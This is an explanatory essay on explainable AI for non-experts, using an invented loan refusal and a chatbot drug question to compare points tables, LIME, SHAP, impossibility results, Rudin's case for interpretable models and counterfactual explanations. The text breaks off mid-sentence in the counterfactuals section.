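# Explaining AI decisions to non-experts: what "how did the system reach this result?" can realistically answer

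## What the question asks, and what can count as an answer

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the 1970s, when a research program called MYCIN diagnosed blood infections using rules written by its makers, and could list the rules it had used for a diagnosis. Such lists became much harder to produce with machine learning, in which computers derive the rules from data instead of engineers writing them. Machine learning models now help banks choose borrowers, and they answer questions about health and law for people who mostly have no technical training. Some of those people ask how the system reached its result.

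Two invented cases show what non-experts may be asking. A woman applies for a loan. Her bank's scoring model gives her 570 points, but the bank requires at least 600, so it refuses the loan. A man who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot replies that he should avoid regular use because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and the two drugs together can strain the kidneys.

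### From input to output

A credit scoring model turns a person's financial record into a number by comparing them with other people. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, says it assigns a person to statistical groups of people who had similar data on file in the past. If many members of a group failed to pay, someone new with a similar record can expect a lower score.

The plainest form of such a model is a points table. SCHUFA switched to one in March 2026, with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999. Each criterion adds or takes away points and the total is the score, as the consumer-finance publisher Biallo explains to its readers. Other models multiply each fact about a person by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The usual formula, logistic regression, is

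p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is a fact, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight that a computer has fitted to past cases. The AMS algorithm, which a private company built for Austria's public employment agency to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work, had this form. Age, education and nationality were among its facts, according to Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025), in *Information that matters*, and it never went into live use. With a handful of weights, anyone can redo the sum on a calculator. Some scoring models instead combine hundreds of decision trees, or pass the facts through a neural network. There the cost of a missed payment depends on everything else in the file, so it has no single weight to look up.

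The chatbot runs on a language model, which repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, or token. Software cuts the man's question into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers. The model multiplies and adds these lists with its own learned numbers, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The learned numbers come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts existing text well. Developers then train it further towards answers that people rate highly. The model contains no entry for "lisinopril with ibuprofen" that somebody could read. Some chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the input, and many models write a chain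 of thought, which is intermediate text that feeds into the final answer.

The company behind the chatbot could, in principle, save every number in this process. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per learned number per token. A model that uses 100 billion learned numbers would therefore perform about 60 trillion operations to write a 300-token reply, and reading them at one per second would take nearly two million years. The record would be accurate, but even a much shorter one would not answer the man's question about his kidneys, because it would contain only arithmetic. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, calls such systems "inscrutable". The definition comes from Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, and means that the rules behind the decisions are so complex, numerous and entangled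 that people cannot understand them.

### Several questions in one

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a paper by IBM researchers, lists nine kinds of question that users might have about an AI system. Three concern the model's training data, output and performance, and one concerns how it works overall. The other five concern a single result: why this, why not that, what if the input were different, what it would take to get another result, and how far the input could change without altering the result. The paper also matches the questions to the available techniques. Perhaps the most common technique, listing the inputs that weighed most in a prediction, answers only "why this".

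A shorter list of six is enough for the two people here. Suppose the bank's model is a table with four criteria. The woman gets 150 points for her payment record, after losing 80 for a missed phone bill. She gets 90 for the age of her oldest account, but would have got 130 if it were three years old. She gets 110 because she has made three recent credit applications, and would have got 160 with two. She gets the maximum of 220 for her low debts, which brings her total to 570.

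| Question | The refused applicant | The chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Which data went in? | Her credit file, and the past borrowers behind the points | His message, any page the chatbot fetched, and the training text |
| Which inputs mattered? | The phone bill, the young account, the three applications | Presumably the two drug names, but he cannot tell |
| What would have changed the result? | Any one of several changes to her file | Perhaps a different drug, perhaps only a different wording |
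| What steps did the computer carry out? | A sum of four numbers and a comparison with 600 | Trillions of multiplications and additions |
| Why is the rule reasonable? | Why a third application should cost 50 points | Why text prediction should yield sound medical advice |
| Is the result correct? | Whether she would have repaid | Whether ibuprofen does harm people on lisinopril |

Answering the question in one row may not answer the question in the next. With the whole table, the woman would know every step of the calculation, but not why a third application should count against her. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* centres on the distinction between rules that people cannot grasp, which need a clear description, and rules like hers that people grasp but find strange, which need a reason. Selbst and Barocas add that people usually supply the reason by intuition, judging a rule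 fair because it sounds right. That is a poor test for machine learning, whose appeal lies partly in finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. They conclude that anyone who wants to know why the rules are what they are has to ask how the developers built the model, since the model alone will not contain the answer.

She also cannot fully check whether the refusal was correct. She can look for errors in her file and redo the addition, but what matters most to her is whether she would have repaid, and nobody will ever observe that because the bank did not lend to her. The man has no usable account of how the chatbot arrived at its warning, but he can check the warning in the leaflet that came with his tablets or with a pharmacist. This is verification, which means establishing that an output is right by comparing it with evidence, independently of how the system produced it. The warning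 would be equally true whether it rested on something close to pharmacology or on a phrase that often follows the word "ibuprofen" in the training text.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, publishes guidance for organisations that owe people an explanation. *What goes into an explanation?* names six types: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data it used, and what the organisation has done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the effects on people. Each type can cover the particular outcome or how the organisation built and ran the system. The guidance gives the primary aim as "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects, which differs from telling her how the result came about. A bank could justify using its model by showing that it tested the model carefully and that the model predicts well, without telling an applicant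 that her phone bill affected the result.

### How people explain things to each other

For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from an explanation. He reports that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. He calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that just as well.

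The right answer can change with the choice of foil, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the bank approved the woman a year ago, when her record differed only in that she had not yet missed the phone bill. If asked why it refused her now and not then, the bank should point to the missed bill. Suppose also that the bank approved her neighbour, who has the same missed payment, debts and number of applications, but an account that is ten years old. If asked why it approved him and refused her, the bank should point to the age of her account.

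A clear foil also makes the explainer's work easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled one a spider instead of a beetle, the explainer only has to say that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. If the foil is simply "not a spider", the explainer has to go through every cause. Miller takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and adds his own warning to builders of AI systems that people often ask only "why?" and that getting them to name the foil may be difficult.

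Two other findings in Miller's survey bear on short answers. People pick one or two causes out of very many, with known biases, and hardly ever expect the full set. Explaining is also social, part of a conversation in which the explainer fits the answer to what the other person seems to believe already. Miller also reports that statistics satisfy people poorly unless a cause comes with them, which may be the hardest of his findings for a credit bureau to act on. "People with files like yours default more often" is a fair description of how scoring works, but it is the kind of answer that leaves the listener asking why.

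A short answer has to select among causes, so it always leaves some out. Any one of three changes would have lifted the woman's score over 600: no missed bill (650 points), an older account (610) or one fewer application (620). A letter that mentions only the bill is true, but it leaves out two other routes to a loan. She also can't tell from it that somebody, most likely whoever set up the bank's letter software, chose which one to mention.

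The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories can handle the contrasts anyway. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports his objection but recommends contrastive answers on practical grounds, because they concern a single case and so are simpler to produce than an account of the whole model. Miller himself cites two authors who hold that people who ask out of curiosity, not surprise, want the unbroken chain of causes. The dispute hardly matters for a refused applicant, since she was clearly hoping for approval. It matters more for the chatbot user, who may have expected a different answer or may just wonder how such a program works.

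### Faithful, plausible, useful

Researchers distinguish several ways in which an explanation can be good, because readers easily confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), on language models, defines plausibility slightly more mildly, as coherence with human reasoning. Usefulness, or utility, is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a better decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the three as complementary, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

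Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. If the bank used one trained on thousands of loan officers' old refusal letters, its letter to the woman would give high debts as the reason, because that is the most common reason in the old letters. The letter would read well and seem reasonable to any loan officer, but her debts earned her full marks. If she believed it, spent a year paying them off and applied again, she would gain nothing from it under this table. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

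An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model works. In one thought experiment, a tool highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what a model relied on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use the tool will do better at their task, even though the highlights are false, because they soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. So an experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions does not establish that the explanations were faithful.

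Reading an explanation closely does not show whether it is faithful either, because a reader who could tell would already have to understand the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the inputs that an explanation lists as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests give conflicting results. Sun optimised language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness, but the gains did not reliably carry over to others. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a perfectly faithful explanation, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. This fits Miller's finding about selection, but an incomplete explanation, like the letter about the phone bill, has a different fault from a false one, like the letter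 about the debts.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count as a goal. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to create trust, persuading people that a decision is right could in some cases matter more than giving them the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that designing for plausibility is an ethical problem because the person who asks wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded, even when the decision is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg seem to have the better case when the explainer and the person asking want different things. The bank would like the woman to accept the refusal, and a persuasive letter helps it achieve that whether or not the letter is true.

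### Models people can follow, and accounts after the fact

One way to avoid an unfaithful account is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation without a separate account. The four-line table above is an example. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output, by a separate procedure or by the model itself, and is not read directly off the model's workings. Most explanations of complex scoring models are post-hoc, and so is a chatbot's reply when someone asks why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is harder to classify because the model writes it before the answer, which depends partly on it, but it can also be a rationalisation.

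Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are among the scholars who want legislators to give up on post-hoc explanation. They prefer interpretable models, even if those are somewhat less accurate. But the claim that a model is interpretable also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg point to attention weights, numbers inside many language models that indicate how strongly one word draws on another. Researchers took them for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether they faithfully reflect how a model reaches its result.

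SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria instead of around 100, and people can add up their own points. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reviewed cases from its advice centres for March to May 2026 and found people whose scores had dropped, some of them markedly, although they could see no change in their own behaviour. Because these people had sought advice, their cases do not show how common the drops were. The points table can show them how their new score was calculated, but not why it is lower than the old one, because the table covers only the new model.

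She may also be looking at the wrong score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) carried the same story under a headline about "invisible" scores. Even if the public model is perfectly interpretable, it can't explain a decision based on another model.

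### Who is asking

The woman and the man also differ in what they can do with an answer. She is an affected person, or decision subject. The bank has acted on the score, and she cannot ignore it. According to the ICO, someone in her position may use the reasons for a decision to challenge it or to change her behaviour and get a better result next time. Data protection law requires organisations to give people some information about the logic of fully automated decisions. She needs to know what was in her file, what counted against her and what she could change. Faithfulness matters a great deal to her because she will act on the answer.

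The man is a user who has to decide whether to rely on an output. Nobody has refused him anything, and he can ignore the output and call a pharmacist. His risk is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. A faithful account of how the model works would help him only if it helped him judge whether the warning is true, and a plausible account could hurt him by making a wrong answer easier to believe.

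Schmude and colleagues let 24 people who knew little or nothing about AI ask whatever they liked about one of two systems, the AMS algorithm or a wristband that detects falls in old people. The participants, who had to vote on whether to adopt the system, included both likely users, such as job counsellors and care workers, and people about whom the systems would make decisions. They asked 18 times what the intention behind a system was and 28 times how it would fit into existing organisations. One counsellor wanted to be sure she could still get to know a jobseeker through conversation. A jobseeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Questions about the training data mostly came up only after the researchers had handed out a version of the IBM list. The participants were voting on a system rather than disputing a refusal, which would push their questions towards purpose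 and away from single results. Even so, much of what they wanted to know was about the institution and could not have been learned from any analysis of the model.

Often a loan officer uses the score to decide on the woman's application, and he may see the same four lines of points as she does. To overrule the model sensibly, he needs to know how often applicants who score just under 600 go on to repay, which a breakdown of her points does not show.

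## Factor scores: which inputs weighed on the result

A bank that uses a points table can show it to an applicant, but a model that combines hundreds of decision trees is too long to show. The usual substitute is a list of factor scores. Each score, which researchers call a feature attribution, shows how much one input pushed the output up or down. A refused applicant might see "income −12.5, savings −17.5", or only the names of the inputs with the largest scores. Factor scores are post-hoc explanations, and the two best-known methods of computing them, LIME and SHAP, can work without examining the model's internals, by feeding it altered versions of the applicant's file and recording the outputs.

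### LIME: a simple model around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for cases similar to one person's, much as a winding coastline looks almost straight over a few metres.

To explain a loan refusal, the software makes a large number of variants of the applicant's file by changing parts of it at random. It runs every variant through the bank's model and notes the results. It then looks for a plain weighted sum of a few inputs that reproduces those results as closely as possible, and it counts the variants that resemble the real file most heavily. In symbols, it picks the simple model g that makes

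Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. Here f is the bank's model, z runs over the variants, and π(z) shrinks as a variant becomes less like the real file. The weights in g are the factor scores. Ribeiro and colleagues needed 5,000 variants and under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

For text, the variants are copies of the message with some words missing. One of the paper's classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones, and it correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost only in the atheist messages it had learned from. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will fail elsewhere, which they couldn't have learned from the 94% accuracy alone.

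An applicant is in a weaker position than the developer because she sees one list and has nothing to compare it with. The scores depend on what counts as "near" and on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random choice of variants among several sources of uncertainty in LIME. If the bank's model bends sharply even close to her file, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this, and suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing that figure to the user. Ordinary programming errors can also distort the scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a mistake in reading LIME's output that reversed every explanation, so that helpful inputs looked harmful. The researchers caught it during development, but a person reading a refusal letter would have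 had no way to notice it.

### SHAP: an average over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a formula that game theorists use to divide the proceeds of joint work. When several people earn money together, what each one adds can depend on who is already there. A person's fair share, called the Shapley value, is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that person joins, averaged over all possible orders in which people could join one at a time. SHAP applies the same formula to a model, with the inputs in place of the people and the output in place of the money.

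The calculation needs a starting point, which may be one typical applicant or an average over many past ones. The software then replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values, one input at a time. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. The last bracket is therefore the change that input i makes when it joins the group S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twelve criteria can line up in about 479 million orders, but they form only 4,096 different groups, so a computer can do the sum exactly. A hundred inputs form more than 10³⁰ groups, and the software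 has to estimate the scores from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a proof that, among methods that give each input one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. First, the scores plus the reference output must equal the applicant's output exactly. Second, an absent input must score zero. Third, an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy all three. The paper also reports user studies in which SHAP agreed better with people's intuitions than other methods did, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

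### Different models, identical scores

Suppose the woman whose own bank refused her applies to a second bank, whose model uses only income and savings and has a pass mark of 52. She scores 30, and the second bank's reference applicant scores 60. To compute her factor scores, the software also needs the model's output for two hypothetical applicants, one with her income and the reference savings, and one with her savings and the reference income. The table gives all four outputs for the bank's model, A, and for model B, which the bank might have used instead.

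| Income | Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 60 | 60 |
| Hers | Reference | 55 | 47.5 |
| Reference | Hers | 50 | 42.5 |
| Hers | Hers | 30 | 30 |

Under model A, her income lowers the score from 60 to 55 if it goes in first, and from 50 to 30 if her savings are already in. These changes of −5 and −20 average −12.5, which is the factor score for income. Her savings change the score by −10 if they go in first and by −25 if they go in second, so their factor score is −17.5. The two factor scores add up to −30, the difference between her score and the reference applicant's. Under model B, her income lowers the score by 12.5 points and her savings lower it by 17.5 in either order, so the factor scores are the same as under model A.

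She would get the same letter from either model. But suppose she builds up ordinary savings while her income stays where it is. Model A then gives her 55 points and a loan, while model B gives her 47.5 and refuses her again. (Ordinary income with her present savings would not be enough under either model.)

The software worked correctly, but the models differ in how the inputs combine. In model A, low savings lower the score by 10 points for somebody with an ordinary income and by 25 for somebody with her income. SHAP averages the two into 17.5, which is not the effect of any change she could make. Factor scores divide the gap between an applicant and a reference, but they don't show what a particular change to her file would do. To find that out, the bank would have to rerun its model with ordinary savings in her file. Telling her the result would be a counterfactual explanation.

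The scores also depend on the choice of reference. If the bank compared her under model A with someone with her income and ordinary savings, her income would score 0 and her savings −25. Both lists are accurate, but only the earlier one counts her income against her. The reference works like Miller's foil, and a letter that gives scores without naming the reference leaves out half of the comparison.

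These problems mostly disappear with models that people can understand with little need for SHAP, such as a points table. Each criterion in the table adds its points regardless of the others, so her SHAP score for a criterion is her points minus the average applicant's points.

### What the scores can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that pairs like A and B always exist for flexible models. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions with one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for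 neural networks. The theorem does not cover LIME.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range that interests her. The proof also covers inputs with a fair number of separate steps. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores do reveal how the model behaves.

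Now take two things that the applicant might want to tell apart, for example whether her result improves or worsens as her savings grow a little. Take any rule for guessing which it is from the factor scores alone. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability of a right guess over all models of the improving kind, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of a right guess over all models of the worsening kind. Then

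specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves one half on both measures, and always guessing "improves" achieves 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No rule that relies on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean when they say that such rules can do no better than random guessing.

They prove it by constructing such models. They fix any behaviour they like near the applicant, then change the model's behaviour further away, where it affects the comparison with the reference data, until her factor score comes out at any number they choose. The same method works in the loan example. A model C with 25 and 20 in the two middle rows of the table also gives her −12.5 for income and −17.5 for savings, yet ordinary savings alone would *lower* her score from 30 to 25.

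This result concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for a model trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They changed single inputs slightly and checked whether the factor scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input being explained, such as LIME, did much better on some tables of data but failed on others, and no method did well on images. Even for a family of very simple one-input formulas, the score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

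They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, as often as necessary. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out with over 90% reliability, and without false alarms, whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, provided that its output can't change too steeply. A bank could run these tests on a credit model in very little time, but the applicant can't because she has only the letter.

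Credit models often consist of decision trees, whose output moves in jumps, and the theorem doesn't directly cover those. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) does cover them, using a more general test based on what someone can rule out after reading an explanation. As far as the applicant knows, the bank might be using any of many models. Her result eliminates the models that would have scored her differently, and her explanation eliminates those that would have come with a different explanation. Each remaining model would give a sample of other possible files some combination of outputs. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a random sample for which it reduces the number of possible combinations. Otherwise she has learned nothing from it about how the model treats any other file, including her own file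 after a change.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, meaning trees with any number of questions in a row. The scores are informative for trees with a depth limit. Depth matters because a person's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its output for files that share at least one value with hers. A deep enough tree can put any finite list of files that share no value with hers into compartments too small to contain any file that does. It can then assign any output to those compartments without changing her scores. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the result holds for any finite number of them.

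The negative result holds even for additive models, which use a separate curve to convert each input into a value and then add up the values. SHAP recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly. But if the curves can jump at any point, a woman who learns that the age of her oldest account lowered her score by 40 points still can't tell how the score would change if the account were one year older.

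Günther and colleagues work in an abstract setting, with perfectly computed scores and data that could take any value. By "rule out" they mean with certainty, so they leave open what somebody could conclude with high probability. Every real model has some finite depth, but they point out that a limit on complexity helps the applicant only if somebody tells her about it, and a list of scores doesn't include it. Being informative is also a weak requirement, since an explanation meets it even if it settles only what happens in a tiny region around her file. They still consider factor scores useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

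### When methods disagree

A data scientist who doubts one method can run another, but the two often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee remembered a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

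Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets, and measured how much each pair of methods agreed on the most important inputs, their order and their direction. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with only seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in more or less opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed even more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of a picture almost identically, but some other pairs agreed on almost nothing.

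Not all of this is error. In model A, if we start from the woman's real file and restore one input at a time to the reference value, income accounts for 20 points and savings for 25. If we start from the reference applicant and put in her values one at a time, income accounts for 5 and savings for 10. SHAP gives 12.5 and 17.5. All six numbers are right, because each pair answers a different question. Even the direction can change: under model C, her low savings subtract 40 points when measured from the reference applicant but add 5 when measured from her own file. This may explain the data scientist's two verdicts on the bankruptcy, though one of the methods may simply have been wrong.

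Krishna and colleagues found that people who work with these methods had no agreed way to choose between conflicting lists. When they were shown pairs of such lists, 86% of their answers amounted to a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do. They favoured the study's version of SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Without an agreed rule, a lender can choose the method that gives the list it prefers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but it would not by itself make the scores more faithful, because two lists can agree and both be misleading.

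### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models from the start. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for people to understand. Her first objection to explaining such models is that every explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

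An explanation may also reproduce a system's results from inputs the system did not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could have used race even if COMPAS did not. Some factor scores are more open to this objection than others. One version of SHAP fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, and it gives a score of zero to anything the model ignores. Another version fills them in with values typical of people who share the known inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite work in which it gives large scores to completely irrelevant inputs. However, because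 the first version ignores the links between inputs, it tests the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a twenty-year-old with a thirty-year-old account.

Rudin also argues that institutions lose little by switching. She calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as ages and payment records). Her best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. People have to type those factors in, and a 1% error rate would leave at least one mistake on most defendants' forms.

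Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret tool was unnecessary, but not that simple rules can match the best machine learning. For that, she has to rely on other studies of reoffending. Readable rules can also be unfair. These three predict an arrest for every 18-year-old man, including one with a clean record, though anyone can see this and object to it, which is a real advantage over COMPAS.

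Rudin's evidence from lending is closer to the applicant's case. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that black boxes had no advantage on the contest's data. To explain why, she conjectures that a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. If so, applicants have reason to worry, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person.

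Rudin therefore suggests a legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been.

### What accuracy costs, and where the argument stops

Interpretable models do sometimes predict worse. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. That is three to five more correct rankings in every hundred pairs. The difference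 would matter to a lender with a large loan book and to the people whom the less accurate model wrongly refuses.

Other results on credit data show smaller gaps. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) used SHAP to find the most useful inputs of a black box, then trained interpretable models on just ten of them. On data from the American lender Lending Club, these models performed about as well as the black box. The method also uses SHAP more modestly, to help developers build a model that applicants can follow.

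Outside lending, the size of the loss depends heavily on the data and the interpretable model used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets with a quality score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best black box 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and the best black box 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as default. An organisation that has seen one simple model fail has therefore not tested enough alternatives to conclude that it needs a black box. Testing more can take time, because the methods that search for the sparsest models took much longer to train.

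Some of the most accurate "interpretable" models are only partly interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an accuracy loss of at most 0.12 percentage points on 55 datasets. Its model predicts by weighting known cases according to their similarity to the new one, and it shows those weights. But a neural network computes the similarity, so a loan applicant could see which past borrowers counted against her without learning why the network rated them as similar to her. Simple models don't guarantee understanding either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found that novices judged models about as well from random scores as from the real weights of simple models.

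*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* answers Rudin more directly. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. The researchers then built a new predictor using only the black box's explanations, and it predicted almost as well as the black box. They conclude that one can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. This is good evidence that the explanations carry information on average. It doesn't answer Rudin's point about the 10%, because a refused applicant receives one explanation and can't tell from a good average whether hers is among the bad ones.

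For lending, Rudin seems to have the stronger case. The measured losses run from nothing to a few points of AUC, and simple scorecards based on logistic regression are still the norm in regulated consumer lending, so most lenders already do what she asks. Her weaker rule would also settle the factual dispute one lender at a time. A bank that says it needs a black box can publish the difference in accuracy and let others judge whether the gain is worth accepting an unreliable explanation.

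The argument doesn't apply to the man who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen. Rudin makes her claim mainly for tables of facts, and extends it to images with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones. No model that a person could follow step by step can hold an open-ended conversation. A narrower tool, such as a printed table of drug interactions, could still have helped him.

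Factor scores are also an awkward fit for language models, because they explain a single number and a chatbot's reply is hundreds of tokens long. The software must first choose a number, such as the probability that the reply begins with a warning, and then remove words from his message to see how that number changes. Removing "lisinopril" would presumably lower the probability, but it would also change the question he was asking. Günther and colleagues restrict their theory to tables and leave language models for later. Even with flawless scores, the man would probably learn only that the names of the two drugs mattered, which he could have guessed.

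## Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this example and proposes that organisations give such explanations to anyone who asks, even after a favourable decision.

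As Models A and B showed, an applicant can't tell from factor scores which change would get her a loan. A counterfactual is still a post-hoc explanation, but it makes one claim about the model, which the bank can easily check by running the model on the altered file. Most of the difficulties concern what the applicant then concludes from it.

### Searching for the closest approved file

Many changes would turn a refusal into an approval, and most of them are useless to the applicant. Doubling her income and clearing all her debts would probably do it. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sufficient change. They borrow the idea from philosophers, who analyse "what if" statements by imagining the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true. In their version, software searches for an altered file x′ that makes

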